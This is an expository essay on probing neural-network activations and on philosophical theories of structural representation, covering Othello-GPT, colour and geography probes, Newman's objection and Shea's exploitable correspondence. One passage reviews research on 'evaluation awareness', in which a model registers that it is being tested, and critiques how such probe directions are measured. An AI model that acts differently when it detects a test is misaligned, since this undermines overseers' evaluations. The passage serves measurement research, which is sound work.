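A sufficiently flexible probe can also itself learn to compute the property. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a way to measure this risk. They probed ELMo, a language network, for the part of speech of each word, using 45 tags. For a *control task*, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same in every sentence. The random tags played no part in ELMo's training, so a probe could predict them only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. The probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

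| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes have similar accuracy but differ in their control results. The nonlinear probe can memorise almost any assignment of tags to words, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence of how ELMo organises grammar. Linear probes were about as accurate on a version of ELMo whose context-processing layers were untrained (96.3%) as on ELMo's trained second layer (96.6%), but their selectivity was lower on the untrained version (20.6 against 31.4). Probes on the untrained version seem to have relied more on recognising individual words.

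Pimentel and colleagues object that the ideal probe for the control task is a pure look-up table, so preferring selective probes means preferring probes that memorise poorly. They see no reason to penalise remembering words, which is part of knowing a language. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, propose counting the bits needed to transmit the labels together with the probe that predicts them, instead of choosing a probe by its selectivity. Activations then score worse if predicting the labels from them requires a complex probe.

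*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, says high selectivity indicates that the activations genuinely encode the property. That claim is too strong for Othello. Most positions are new after a few moves, so a probe gains little by memorising them. The main worry was that the probe had learned the rules of capture, and random labels do not test for that because no rule generates them. The untrained network is a better control, and the nonlinear probe failed on it.

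A control task has to preserve any shortcut the probe could use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict whether transplanting a state from a written chain of reasoning will help a model reach the right answer. Early states help more often than late ones, so a probe could score well by detecting a state's position in the chain. The experimenters therefore shuffled the real labels among states at the same position, and their probes still beat this control. A probe of an Othello model could use a similar shortcut, since the number of empty squares falls by one with every move.

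*Refit the Probe* (2026) applies the idea to networks that resemble Othello-GPT more closely because they have to keep track of a changing state. The tasks were to track nested brackets, the order of three shuffled objects, and whether a running count is odd or even. With labels swapped between sequences, the probes did no better than they could from position alone (for example, 50% for odd or even). With the right labels, they were almost perfect, apart from one case at 93.8%. This is good evidence that the activations made the states easy to extract.

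### Directions that depend on the prompt

Some researchers find a direction in activation space without training a classifier. They take the average activation over prompts that have some feature and subtract the average over prompts that lack it. Several groups have used this method to look for "evaluation awareness", in which a model registers that it is being tested, and then compared the resulting scores across models.

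Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, tested how far the result depends on the wording. He wrote six ways of announcing a test and six ways of suggesting ordinary use, and combined them into 36 pairs, keeping the task texts identical. Directions from the same pair of wordings but different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Directions from different pairs had a similarity of 0.3749, an angle of about 68°. Of the variance in the directions, 27.3% was common to all the wordings.

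The scores were equally unstable. In one family of four models, the correlation between score and model size was +0.94 with one wording and −0.82 with another, although both announced the test in the same words. Noël also scrambled the signs of the differences, so that the resulting directions could contain no information about evaluation. These directions still reached 70% to 116% of the published scores, probably because the test prompts differ from the ordinary ones in vocabulary and format, and a classifier that only counted words could tell them apart almost perfectly.

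Noël's result concerns a method of measurement, and he does not conclude that models fail to represent being tested. His variance estimates come mainly from one family of models, although he compared the directions in ten models from four families. The result still undermines the inference from "this direction separates the examples" to "this direction is the vehicle". If each wording yields its own direction, a good score is no reason to single out one of them as the state that does the representing. The board probes are less exposed to this problem, because the rules of Othello fix the labels and experimenters don't have to choose words to evoke a captured disc.

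### A world model as two routes to the same map

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg base their definition of a world model on probing, and add conditions that exclude hollow results of this kind. Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner. The world $W$ is a living room, and a camera turns each state $w$ of the room into an input $\alpha(w)$. The first part of the network, $f_1$, turns that input into an activation pattern, and the rest, $f_2$, turns that pattern into motor commands.

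The candidate model $M$ is a floor plan with the robot's position marked on it. There are two routes from the room to the plan. A surveyor could draw the plan by looking at the room, which corresponds to a function $\varphi$ from $W$ to $M$. Alternatively, one could let the camera and the first part of the network do their work and then apply a probe $g$ to the activations. The network contains the model if both routes always lead to the same plan:

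$$g\big(f_1(\alpha(w))\big) = \varphi(w)$$

Mathematicians say that such a diagram *commutes*. In practice the equation holds only approximately, and a loose fit suggests that the model explains only part of what the network does.

Both $g$ and $\varphi$ must come from classes of simple functions chosen in advance. Otherwise one could pick any $g$, define $\varphi$ as its output, and find a model in every network. $g$ is usually linear. For $\varphi$, it is often enough that a person can understand the description, though this is harder to make precise.

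In Othello-GPT, the world is the game, $\alpha$ produces the list of moves, and $M$ is the board with each square marked "mine", "yours" or "empty". The linear probe makes the diagram commute with an error rate of 0.4%.

### Learned, emergent and causal

A world model is *learned* if no equally simple function maps the input directly to $M$. This excludes models that were already in the data, and Li, Viégas and Wattenberg give two examples of how easily data can contain such a model.

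A probe can succeed because of word co-occurrence. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, found that linear probes on language models could predict where places are and when historical figures lived. But places near each other tend to appear in similar texts, so a table of which words occur together already contains a rough map. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) develops a theory of this effect. If how often two place names occur together depends mainly on the distance between the places, then simple word-embedding models, which give each word a fixed list of numbers, will arrange the names on a curved, map-like surface from which linear probes can recover the coordinates.

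*World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) measured how much of the original result such word vectors can reproduce. On Gurnee and Tegmark's own lists of places and people, averaged word vectors explained 50–59% of the variance in coordinates and 42–57% in year of death. The published figures for Llama-2 models were 88–91% and 79–84%. Much of the gap came from ambiguous names. Fixed vectors for individual Wikipedia entries reached 79% for coordinates and 80% for year of death, compared with about 90% and 82% for the smallest Llama-2 model on the same items.

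The language model was still more precise, with a median error of 758 km against 2,448 km. But knowing only a place's country would account for at least 96% of the variance, and neither method ordered places within a country well. When Barenholtz held out a whole continent, every method did worse than guessing the average position. He claims only that decoding cannot distinguish a map from a rich set of associations, not that language models lack a map.

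The "learned" condition needs care when the input gives each place name its own dimension. A linear function can then assign every name its coordinates, so no knowledge of geography could count as learned. A fair comparison has to test the function on names it was not fitted to. Word vectors allow such a comparison, although their geographic information also comes from training on text.

The other example comes from dynamical systems theory. Suppose the state of a system has $n$ dimensions and changes smoothly, and an observer records one number at each step. Under mild conditions, by Takens's theorem, a window of $2n+1$ successive readings contains a smoothly deformed copy of the full state. A pendulum's state has two dimensions, angle and speed, so five successive readings of the angle are enough. A network trained to predict the next reading might therefore contain a copy of the full state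 simply because its input did.

A world model is *emergent* if no simple function leads from the network's output to $M$. If a network is trained to classify reviews as positive or negative, finding the reviewer's sentiment inside it is unsurprising. A more interesting case is a 2017 network that was trained only to predict the next character of Amazon reviews, yet had a single unit that tracked sentiment. Othello-GPT's model of the board seems to qualify as emergent, since many different boards allow the same legal moves. A probe for whether D3 is a legal move would fail the condition, because the network has to output that information.

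A world model is *causal* if it predicts some aspect of the network's output. In the diagram, applying the probe and then a further function on $M$ must give the same result as running the rest of the network and looking at that aspect of its output. If $M$ determines the whole output, the model is causally complete, which is unlikely outside small artificial tasks. The sentiment unit is causal but incomplete, because it affects whether the next sentence is favourable but does not determine the next letter.

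This condition excludes a model in a subspace that later layers do not use. If the board is encoded in one part of the activations and later layers use only another part, a probe would find the board, but the finding would explain nothing about the network's output. However, if the later layers use a second copy of the board, the unused copy will still predict the output perfectly on ordinary inputs, because the two copies always agree. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg therefore recommend testing the equation on activations that ordinary inputs do not produce, which requires interventions such as the Othello edits.

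Something close to an unread subspace occurs in practice. In *Encoded Early, Used Late*, Okamoto and Sarti (2026) had an 80-layer language model discuss research with partners at four levels of expertise, from school student to professor. The partners never stated their level, but a probe at layer 8 identified it with 79% accuracy (chance was 25%). Yet transplanting the difference between two levels of expertise at that layer had almost no effect on a late layer (0.01 on a scale where 1 is a complete transfer). The effect was 0.86 when the transplant was made at layer 36 and above 0.90 from layer 40, although by then the probes were close to chance. The experiment used only one model and 28 dialogues, and it measured the effect with another probe, at a depth where expertise was hard to decode. But a check that used no probe also found that early changes had little effect and later ones had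 much more.

*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports a similar mismatch within a single layer. The study split the activations into many separate features. Some affected the probe's answer but not the model's, and others affected both, so a probe's direction can mix features the model uses with features it doesn't.

### Information, usable information and use

*Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) sorts the ways scientists and philosophers talk about representation into three levels. At the first, a state represents whatever it carries information about. At the second, the information must also be relevant to the system's goals or in a format the system could use. At the third, the system must actually use it.

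The retina illustrates the difference between the first two levels. It carries information about which objects are in view, but in a format that takes many more steps of processing to untangle. Relevance is separate from format. A rat's brain might encode the texture of a maze's walls in a convenient format even though the texture doesn't help the rat find its way out.

Decodability by an unrestricted probe belongs to the first level. Baker and colleagues place linear decoding at the second, because choosing a linear probe means guessing what later parts of the system could extract. The guess is reasonable for an artificial network, since each layer begins by computing weighted sums. But the researcher supplies both this guess and any assumption about the system's goals, and evidence at the second level can't settle a disagreement about either. Linear probes on Othello-GPT therefore show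 that the board is available to later layers, but reaching the third level requires the edits.

Philosophers usually want more than the first level because information alone doesn't determine what counts as an error. Mutual information depends on how reliably activation patterns go with states of the world, not on which pattern goes with which state. If we swapped a network's codes for "mine" and "yours" on every square, $I(Z;h)$ would stay the same. Baker and colleagues give the example of glasses that flip the visual image. Someone who puts them on reaches left for an object on the right, and it is natural to say that the person's visual system misrepresents where the object is. But because the flip is reversible, the visual system carries as much information about the object's position as before.

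Occasional mistakes raise the same difficulty. Suppose a brain area responds identically to faces and to electrical sockets that look like faces. We could say the area represents faces and is wrong about sockets, but based on the information alone, we could equally say it represents "a face or a socket" and is always right. We can call the response to a socket an error only if we assume that the area's task is to find faces, which the correlation does not establish.

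Information also doesn't pick out a single content, because the same activity can carry information about several things. A cell in the visual cortex that responds to a bright patch beside a dark one carries information about an edge in the image, a boundary between two objects and a fragment of texture. Similarly, the activations from which a probe reads the disc on D5 carry information about the moves that captured that disc and the moves that are now legal. A probe trained on any of these labels might succeed, but this would show only that the label the experimenter chose is one possible reading of the activations.

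## Structural correspondence, and why it is not enough

If someone swaps two dots on a road map, the distances between the dots no longer match the distances between the towns. The swap doesn't change the mutual information, but a theory based on relations can count it as a mistake. Many philosophers therefore hold that internal states represent partly because relations among them match relations among things in the world. Activation patterns often match the world in this way, but without further conditions, almost everything else does too.

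### Reasoning about the map instead of the road

Swoyer (1991) argued in *Structural representation and surrogative reasoning* that many apparently different kinds of representation are cases of a single relation, which depends on a structure that the representation and its object share. The shared structure lets someone reason about the representation and apply the conclusions to the object.

Suppose towns A, B, C and D lie along a straight road at 0, 1, 3 and 7 km from its western end. When a network processes their names, its activations along one direction are 0.1, 0.3, 0.7 and 1.5, so each kilometre adds 0.2. Someone with only the activations and the scale could work out that C lies between B and D, and that D is (1.5 − 0.7)/0.2 = 4 km from C. The example has only one dimension, like a thermometer. Maley argues in *Structural Representation is Analog Representation* that maps and photographs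 extend the thermometer's principle to more dimensions.

Two other works helped develop the idea. Cummins (1996) devoted a chapter of *Representations, Targets, and Attitudes* to isomorphism, as part of a theory that starts from the problem of error. O'Brien and Opie (2004), in *Notes towards a structuralist theory of mental representation*, built on second-order resemblance, in which the relations among the representing items match the relations among the things they represent, but the items need not share any properties with those things. A paint sample, by contrast, resembles the paint in the tin directly, because it has the same colour.

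Few of these philosophers think resemblance is enough by itself. O'Brien holds in *How Does Mind Matter?* that a map represents something only through its effects on someone who uses it.

### Relations and patterns of relations

Artiga, in *Understanding Structural Representations*, gives a formal definition that he takes from the philosopher Nicholas Shea. Let V be a relation among vehicles and H a relation among things in the world. There is a structural correspondence between them if some function $f$ maps the vehicles onto the things in such a way that, for every pair of vehicles $a$ and $b$:

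$$V(a,b) \leftrightarrow H(f(a), f(b))$$

In the example, $f$ maps 0.1 to A, 0.3 to B, 0.7 to C and 1.5 to D. If V is the relation "greater than" and H is the relation "further east than", the condition holds for every pair.

The correspondence is an *isomorphism* if $f$ is also one-to-one, so that each town has exactly one activation. A *homomorphism* requires only that whenever V holds between two vehicles, H holds between the things they map to. Suppose V is "exceeds by at least 0.5". Whenever one activation exceeds another by that much, its town is further east, so the mapping is a homomorphism. The reverse fails because B is further east than A, but B's activation of 0.3 exceeds A's activation of 0.1 by only 0.2. Brains and networks are noisy, so philosophers usually require something weaker than a perfect isomorphism. But a weaker condition is easier to meet by accident, and a relation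 V that never held between any two vehicles would satisfy the one-way condition trivially.

The two sides do not have to share the same relation. On a printed map of the road, distances on paper match distances on the ground, so both sides involve distance. In the activations, numerical differences match the distances on the ground, so the two sides share a pattern but not a relation. Newman (1928), in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*, gives the example of a group of people, some of whom know each other. A drawing with a dot for each person and a line between each pair of acquaintances has the same structure as the group, although being joined by a line is nothing like being acquainted. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, makes the same point about activations, which could not correspond to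 space or colour if both sides had to share the same relation.

### Newman's objection

There are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways to assign the four activations to the four towns. How many of them count as structural correspondences depends on which relations one compares. (Betweenness relates three things instead of two, but the definition extends to it in the obvious way.)

| Relation among activations | Relation among towns | Assignments that fit, out of 24 |
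|---|---|---|
| lies between | lies between | 2 |
| is greater than | is further east than | 1 |
| is different from | is a different town from | 24 |
| any relation one likes | is further east than | 24 |

The two assignments that preserve betweenness are the true one and its mirror image, which puts 0.1 at D and 1.5 at A. The last row is the worrying one. Take a scrambled assignment that sends 0.1 to C, 0.3 to A, 0.7 to D and 1.5 to B. "Is greater than" no longer matches "is further east than", but we can define a new relation that does. Let it hold between 1.5 and 0.3, because B is further east than A, between 0.1 and 0.3, because C is further east than A, and so on through all six pairs of towns. The general recipe is:

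$$V_f(a,b) \;\text{ holds exactly when }\; H(f(a), f(b)) \;\text{ holds}$$

This makes the definition of structural correspondence true automatically, whatever $f$ is.

The mathematician Max Newman raised this objection against the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who had argued in *The Analysis of Matter* (1927) that we can know only the structure of the unperceived physical world. Newman replied that we would then know only that *some* relation gives the world that structure. Such a relation exists for any collection with the right number of members, so we would learn nothing beyond how many things the world contains.

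A claim that a network's activations share "a structure" with the world is equally empty if it doesn't specify the relation. But Shea (2013) points out in *Millikan's Isomorphism Requirement* that the requirement becomes very hard to meet once someone specifies the relations on both sides. With ten towns along the road, only two of the 3,628,800 possible assignments preserve betweenness. A researcher who names both relations before looking at the data makes a claim that could easily turn out false.

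Isaac (2019) suggests that appeals to isomorphism outside mathematics are allegorical. If so, a philosopher can use the idea of matching relations without counting any list of pairs as a relation, as mathematicians do. That seems a fair account of what most people mean when they compare a network to a map, but they still have to say which relations they allow.

### Do only natural relations count?

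The obvious reply to Newman is to exclude artificial relations and allow only real ones, such as "is greater than" among activations. The list of six pairs would then be excluded, because the pairs have nothing in common except that somebody wrote them down.

Newman considered this reply. He called a relation *fictitious* if its only property is that it holds between the things it holds between. He argued that excluding fictitious relations does not help, because too many real ones remain. In his example, we already know one structure of four events and use it to name them *a*, *α*, *β* and *γ*. The relation "denoted by letters of different alphabets" then links the first event to each of the others and holds between no other pair, and it is not fictitious in Newman's sense. A defender of the reply therefore has to distinguish important relations from trivial ones. Newman saw no way to do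 that for events nobody can perceive, and he thought it absurd to treat importance as a basic, unanalysable feature of the world.

The example with the alphabets looks like a trick, since the names come from us. A defender could demand relations that depend on the physical workings of the network. But the scrambled assignment can meet that demand too. Consider this function of an activation $x$:

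$$g(x) = 3 - 15(x - 0.1) + 32.5\max(0,\, x - 0.3) - 25\max(0,\, x - 0.7)$$

The function $g$ maps 0.1 to 3, 0.3 to 0, 0.7 to 7 and 1.5 to 1, and these outputs are the positions in kilometres of C, A, D and B. A later layer could compute $g$ with two ReLUs, which output zero when their input is negative, plus a direct connection. "Produces a larger value of $g$" would then be as physical a relation as any in the network, and it matches "is further east than" under the scrambled assignment. We could construct a similar function for each of the other assignments, so all 24 pass again.

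One could restrict the mapping to weighted sums, as linear probes do. This constrains the mapping well along a single direction, where a weighted sum can only preserve or reverse the order of the activations, but much less well in a real activation space. If the four towns produce four patterns of 512 numbers each, some weighted sum will nearly always send them to any four positions one chooses, for the same reason that a linear probe can fit 512 coin tosses. The restriction matters only when there are many more items than dimensions, or when the experimenter tests the mapping on items not used to fit it.

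The activations alone therefore do not determine which relation counts. Knowing which relation the later layers respond to would help. Newman could not appeal to such evidence, because Russell's unperceived events could not be observed, but an experimenter can inspect a network's later layers.

### One structure, many contents

Suppose we do settle on "is greater than" and on differences between activations. The four activations then match the four towns, but they match the years 2000, 2001, 2003 and 2007 equally well, and so would four towns in another country with the same spacing. Requiring the mapping to preserve more structure leaves fewer ways to assign the activations within one domain. For example, if the mapping must preserve which gaps are larger, we can't reverse the order of the towns, because the widest gap between neighbouring activations (0.7 to 1.5) would then correspond to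 the shortest stretch of road. But adding such requirements can't rule out a second domain with the same structure.

This also makes error hard to explain. Suppose the network produces 1.1 for C instead of 0.7. On the scale of 0.2 per kilometre, that puts C at 5 km, which is wrong. But the activations now perfectly match a different road, with towns at 0, 1, 5 and 7 km. If a set of vehicles represents whatever it matches, these activations represent that road accurately.

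Cummins avoids this result by separating a representation's *content* from its *target*. He imagines a chess program that is evaluating a move and has to describe the position that would follow. It describes a different position, a stalemate, and so it rejects the move. The content of the description is the stalemate, and its target is the position that would have followed. In his words, "Error lives in the gap between target and content". In the road example, the content could be the road with a town at 5 km, while the target is the actual road.

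This seems right, but the correspondence does not supply the target. Cummins says the target is fixed by the function of producing the description at that point in the program. A programmer gave the chess program that function, and we would have to find something that gives a trained network such a function. Shea draws a similar lesson from the philosopher Ruth Millikan's biological theory. He argues that functions alone fix content in her theory, although she presents isomorphism as the basic relation between a representation and what it represents.

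### Colour terms and colour space

The best-known early comparison between language models and a perceptual space is *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (Abdou, Kulmizev et al., 2021). It compared three language models trained only on text (BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA) with CIELAB, a system that gives each colour coordinates for lightness, red against green, and blue against yellow. The distance between two colours in CIELAB corresponds to how different they look to people.

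For the main comparison they used 18 common colour terms. They located each term in CIELAB by averaging the colour samples that people had given that name. To get a model's vector for each term, they put the term into template sentences of the form "the skirt is red" and averaged the activations. They then ranked the pairs of terms by similarity, once using the model's vectors and once using CIELAB, and compared the two rankings. This method, representational similarity analysis, needs no trained probe. The score is Kendall's τ, which is 1 if the rankings agree completely and about 0 if they are unrelated.

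BERT's best layer scored 0.24 and ELECTRA's 0.23. A τ of 0.24 means that about 62% of the comparisons agree between the two spaces, compared with 50% by chance, so the correspondence is real but loose. When the experimenters shuffled the colours among the terms, the correlations were no longer statistically significant. Newman wrote at the end of his article that even someone who found a respectable class of relations would still need evidence that some structures do *not* arise from any relation in that class. The shuffling control provides such evidence, because the experimenters chose one measure of similarity in advance and the shuffled colours did not fit it.

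But simpler methods came close. FastText, which gives each word a single fixed vector, scored 0.23, and the best table of word co-occurrences scored 0.17. Colour terms that often appear in fixed phrases, such as "Red Army" and "Black Death", matched colour space less well, which suggests that the models learned the structure from how people use the words. In a preliminary test, models also trained on images did about as well as the text-only ones.

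The experimenters also fitted a linear map from the models' vectors to the CIELAB coordinates of 330 colour samples. These results look much stronger, with a selectivity (explained variance minus the variance explained on shuffled samples) of up to 0.78, but the co-occurrence tables reached 0.70 to 0.72. BERT averaged 0.73 across its layers even when given each colour term alone, where its average τ was only 0.01.

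The design probably explains the discrepancy. Each sample's vector was an average of the vectors of the names people gave it, weighted by how many people chose each name. If the 18 term vectors are linearly independent, a linear map can send each one to any colour, then predict a sample's colour by mixing the colours of its names. Eighteen arbitrary vectors would do nearly as well, apart from the effect of a penalty on large weights. The score therefore seems to measure mainly how well people's choice of names predicts a sample's colour. Shuffling the samples does not reveal this, because it also breaks the link between names and colours. Shuffling the vectors among the terms would have been a better control.

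### Places and dates

*Language Models Represent Space and Time* uses many more items, which leaves less room for accidental fits. Gurnee and Tegmark ran names through existing Llama-2 and Pythia models and trained only the probes. Williams mistakenly writes that they trained the language models on a special dataset of dates and locations. The difference matters because it would be unsurprising if a network trained on locations organised names by location.

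For each of six lists of names, they fitted a linear probe to the activations at the last token of each name and tested it on held-out names. Nonlinear probes did hardly any better. The table gives results for the largest Llama-2 model, which has 70 billion parameters. $R^2$ is the share of the variance in the true coordinates or dates that the probe explains.

| Names | Number | $R^2$ | Error, ordinary test | Error, whole block held out |
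|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places in the world | 39,585 | 0.911 | 0.071 | 0.164 |
| Places in the United States | 29,997 | 0.864 | 0.121 | 0.188 |
| Places in New York City | 19,838 | 0.359 | 0.262 | 0.433 |
| Historical figures (year of death) | 37,539 | 0.835 | 0.115 | 0.119 |
| Songs, films and books | 31,321 | 0.885 | 0.105 | 0.122 |
| News headlines | 28,389 | 0.746 | 0.182 | 0.200 |

The last two columns address a version of Newman's problem. Suppose the model has a separate direction for each country, such as "in France" or "in Peru", all at right angles. The patterns for any two countries are then equally far apart, so they distinguish the countries but carry no information about where they are. A linear probe could still produce an excellent map by learning each country's latitude and longitude from the probe's training data and using them to weight the directions. Gurnee and Tegmark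 point out that the probe, not the model, would then have learned the geography.

To test this, they left out one block at a time when fitting the probe: a country for the world list, a state for the United States, a century for historical figures and so on. The error is the share of other names whose predicted positions are closer to the true location than the name's own prediction, so guessing gives 0.5. If every country had its own separate direction in the activations, the probe would have no basis for placing a country left out of the fit, and the error should be near 0.5. It was 0.164, more than twice the ordinary error but much better than guessing. The probes tended to put a missing country in the right direction relative to the others, though not in the right place.

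Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model itself has learned something spatial, and accept that it does not rule out a hierarchy of yes-or-no features that cross national borders, such as regions. Barenholtz later found that probes failed when a whole continent was left out, which fits that possibility. Leaving out a century barely changed the error for dates, but most of the missing centuries had neighbours on both sides in the training data, so the probe only had to interpolate. For New York, the error with a borough left out was close to that of guessing.

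The match also depends on context. Putting ten random tokens before a name made the probes noticeably worse, whereas explicitly asking the model for the location made little difference. Gurnee and Tegmark describe their maps as ingredients of a world model and conjecture that the language model uses them as part of something larger.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Both studies concern models that are now old, but more recent work has found similar correspondences and has done more to explain them. If the 2026 theory of symmetry in language statistics is right, we should expect almost any system that compresses text well to have a structural match with geography, so we learn little about how a particular model works by finding one.

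The Othello networks are a cleaner case because their vocabulary contains no information about the layout of the board. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg found that squares close together on the board have codes close together in activation space. They did not train their probe to reproduce the board's layout, so the match is harder to attribute to the probe.

The scrambled vocabularies in *MetaOthello* show how much a freely chosen mapping can contribute to measured similarity. A rotation preserves every distance and angle within a set of directions, so it is a much stricter mapping than an arbitrary linear one. But a well-chosen rotation still made random directions look fairly similar, so much of a high score can come from fitting the rotation. The score also compares two sets of activations with each other, so showing that either corresponds to the board takes a further step.

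### From similarity to reference

Some researchers take that further step. Goldstein and Levinstein list structural isomorphism among five conditions on mental representation, and they hold that studies of colour and direction show that language models meet this condition. Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, gives the most developed argument. He separates *inferential* semantics, or how pieces of text relate to one another, from *referential* semantics, or how words relate to the world. Hardly anyone denies that language models have inferential semantics, so he concentrates on referential semantics.

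His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A language model is too small to memorise its training text, so it has to find other ways to guess missing words. Organising concepts as they are organised in the world is a good way.
2. As a result, the geometry of its activations resembles that of independently obtained representations, such as other languages, image models and measurements of brain activity.
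3. The resemblance is close enough for simple mappings to link the spaces, sometimes without any matched examples. Researchers have extracted bilingual dictionaries in this way.
4. If models had only inferential semantics, this would be impossible. So they have at least *weak* referential semantics, meaning reference to some representation of the world. *Strong* referential semantics would be reference to the world itself.

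Søgaard replies to Newman in a footnote that the correspondences are not trivial, because the measure of similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors, is fixed in advance. He adds that the correspondences are homomorphisms at best, and that a world model is by definition a graph whose relations people can interpret.

The point about cosines is sound and explains why the shuffled colours could fail. It shows that the match is a real finding, but not that the network uses the cosine. Later layers compute weighted sums, and two patterns at a small angle to each other can have very different effects if the weights emphasise the dimensions in which they differ. Søgaard replies that models do use such geometry, and cites work in which they complete analogies by vector arithmetic. That is evidence for those tasks, but the same may not be true of colours or cities.

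His other two points are weaker. A homomorphism is easier to find than an isomorphism, so requiring only a homomorphism makes the triviality problem worse. Requiring the relations to be interpretable brings back the outside interpreter whom Ramsey wanted to exclude, because somebody has to interpret them.

The fourth step also overstates what the bilingual dictionaries show. English and German speakers talk about similar things in similar ways, so two models of word use could line up even if neither referred to anything beyond text. Alignment with images is better evidence because one side is not made of words, although the structure that the language model mirrors could still be primarily that of the text. In both cases a researcher computes the mapping, and the fact that it can be computed does not show that the language model contains it.

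Søgaard also lists the traditional objection that resemblance is symmetric. If BERT's colour terms resemble CIELAB, then CIELAB resembles BERT's colour terms, but nobody thinks that CIELAB represents BERT. Something else has to make one side the representation, and Søgaard proposes use. He argues that language models rely on these correspondences and succeed because of them, and he cites studies in which models that more closely match the structure of knowledge bases, or of models of other languages, perform better. But more or better training data could improve both the match and the performance without either causing the other. To find out whether a model succeeds because its activations match the world, one would have to disturb the match in that model and see whether its performance suffers.

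## Correspondence that the system exploits

To rule out trivial and idle correspondences, most structuralists require that the system use the correspondence and that this use explain why the system succeeds. Artiga (2026) counts Swoyer, O'Brien and Opie, Ramsey, and Shea among the defenders of some version of this view. In Lee and Calder's summary of the consensus, which Williams quotes, a system undertakes a task, the outcome depends on a component that structurally resembles things relevant to the task, and success depends on how close the resemblance is.

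### Shea's exploitable correspondence

Shea (2014), in *Exploited isomorphism and structural representation*, argued that an isomorphism can help to fix content only if the system uses it, and therefore only if the system can use it. He later spelled out what makes a correspondence usable, with a separate requirement for each side. Let V again be a relation among vehicles and H a relation among things in the world. A structural correspondence between them is *exploitable* if:

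- processing in the system is systematically sensitive to V; and
- H, and the things it relates, matter to the system's tasks.

The system *exploits* the correspondence if the match also explains how it performs those tasks, and explains this directly.

Shea illustrates the requirement about V with the colour of neurons. Neurons might differ slightly in hue, and the differences might happen to match some relation among nearby objects. The hues would still represent nothing, because nothing in the brain takes a difference in hue as input.

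His main positive example is the rat hippocampus, a brain region that contains *place cells*. Each place cell fires when the rat is in one part of a familiar space. This only correlates individual cells with places, and a rat could learn to press a lever whenever a certain cell fires without its brain comparing that cell with any other. But cells for neighbouring places also tend to activate each other. When the rat is resting or about to set off, its place cells fire in sequences that trace routes, some of which lead to food.

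Suppose one sequence reaches the food in four steps and another in seven, and the rat takes the route with the shorter sequence. This is a good way to choose because cells that activate each other correspond to places that are close together. If learning had linked two cells whose places lie on opposite sides of a wall, the rat might choose a path it could not follow. Here V is co-activation and H is closeness, and the match between them helps explain how the rat finds a short route.

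The word "directly" excludes correspondences that matter only because they correlate with another one. Even if co-activation happened to match differences in brightness better than it matched distance, distance would still be the better candidate for the content, because the length of the rat's journey depends on it. Brightness would be relevant only as a sign of distance.

Shea's account also answers the problem that the scrambled towns posed for structural correspondence. A later layer could compute a function that puts the four towns in the wrong order, but Shea counts only relations that the processing is already sensitive to. He also requires the relation to exist independently of how later processing reacts. Otherwise a look-up table with an arbitrary response to each vehicle would create a relation through its responses, and all 24 assignments would qualify again.

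That last requirement is harder to apply to an artificial network than to a rat. Each layer begins by computing weighted sums with weights set by training, so it is unclear whether "has a larger weighted sum" is a relation that was already there or one that the later layer creates. The demand for *systematic* sensitivity helps. If the same weights also put new towns in the right order, the layer must be responding to a pattern that the towns' activations share, because a table of arbitrary responses would have no entry for a new town.

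### One dance at a time

A system can leave an obvious correspondence unused. A honeybee that has found nectar performs a dance, and similar dances correspond to similar directions. But the bees that follow a dance fly off based on that dance alone, without comparing it with another.

Shea calls such a system of signals organised. Organisation is useful because a slightly inaccurate dance still sends the bees in roughly the right direction. However, the relation between two dances has no content of its own. It would have content only if the system used it to decide what to do on a single occasion, as the rat does when it compares routes.

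This distinction weakens the case for maps in language models. Gurnee and Tegmark's probes recovered a map of the world from thousands of separate place names. A model that processes one city's name may respond only to where that city's activation lies, much as a bee responds to one dance. A researcher who collects all the activations could then see the map, even if the model never used the relations between them. Asking which of two cities is further north would be a better test, because the model would have to process both names to answer.

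### Gładziejewski's four conditions

Gładziejewski (2015), in *Explaining Cognitive Phenomena with Internal Representations*, proposes a more demanding standard to meet Ramsey's challenge. He asks how people use ordinary maps and what an internal component would have to do to play a similar role. He offers four conditions that are together sufficient for a mechanism to count as representational, though he does not claim that every representation must meet all four.

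His example, which he takes from Cummins by way of Ramsey, is a toy car that has to drive through an S-shaped track. The car contains a groove of the same shape. As the car moves forward, a rudder slides along the groove and turns the steering wheel.

*Structural resemblance* requires that the component share the structure of what it represents and that the mechanism's success depend on this shared structure. The car, for example, crashes if someone reshapes the groove or the track.

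*Action guidance* requires the component to control what another part does. The groove guides the steering wheel, whose movements have to suit the track even though the wheel has no contact with it.

These two conditions are not enough. A key opens a lock because their shapes fit, but nobody thinks the key represents the lock. Gładziejewski therefore adds *decouplability*, which requires that a representation can do its job when the thing it represents is absent. In the weak form, neither the representation nor the part of the system that uses it has causal contact with that thing. The toy car meets this condition because only its body touches the track. In the strong form, the whole system has no causal contact with the thing represented. Gładziejewski imagines a car that carries a miniature car and track inside it and uses them to try out different grooves before it sets off.

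The remaining condition is *error detection*. Gładziejewski takes it from the theorist Mark Bickhard, who pointed out that no organism can step outside itself to compare its representations with the world. But it can register that an action has failed. One car might count how often it hits the sides of the track and change its groove after too many bumps. Another might predict its distance sensors' readings and compare the predictions with the actual readings. The original toy car can do neither, so it illustrates the other conditions without meeting the full standard.

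Gładziejewski also explains the error as a mismatch between two tracks. If the car enters an S-shaped track with a groove of some other shape, the groove represents the track on which the car would have succeeded, not the one it is on. This is close to Cummins's distinction between content and target, except that for Gładziejewski success determines the content.

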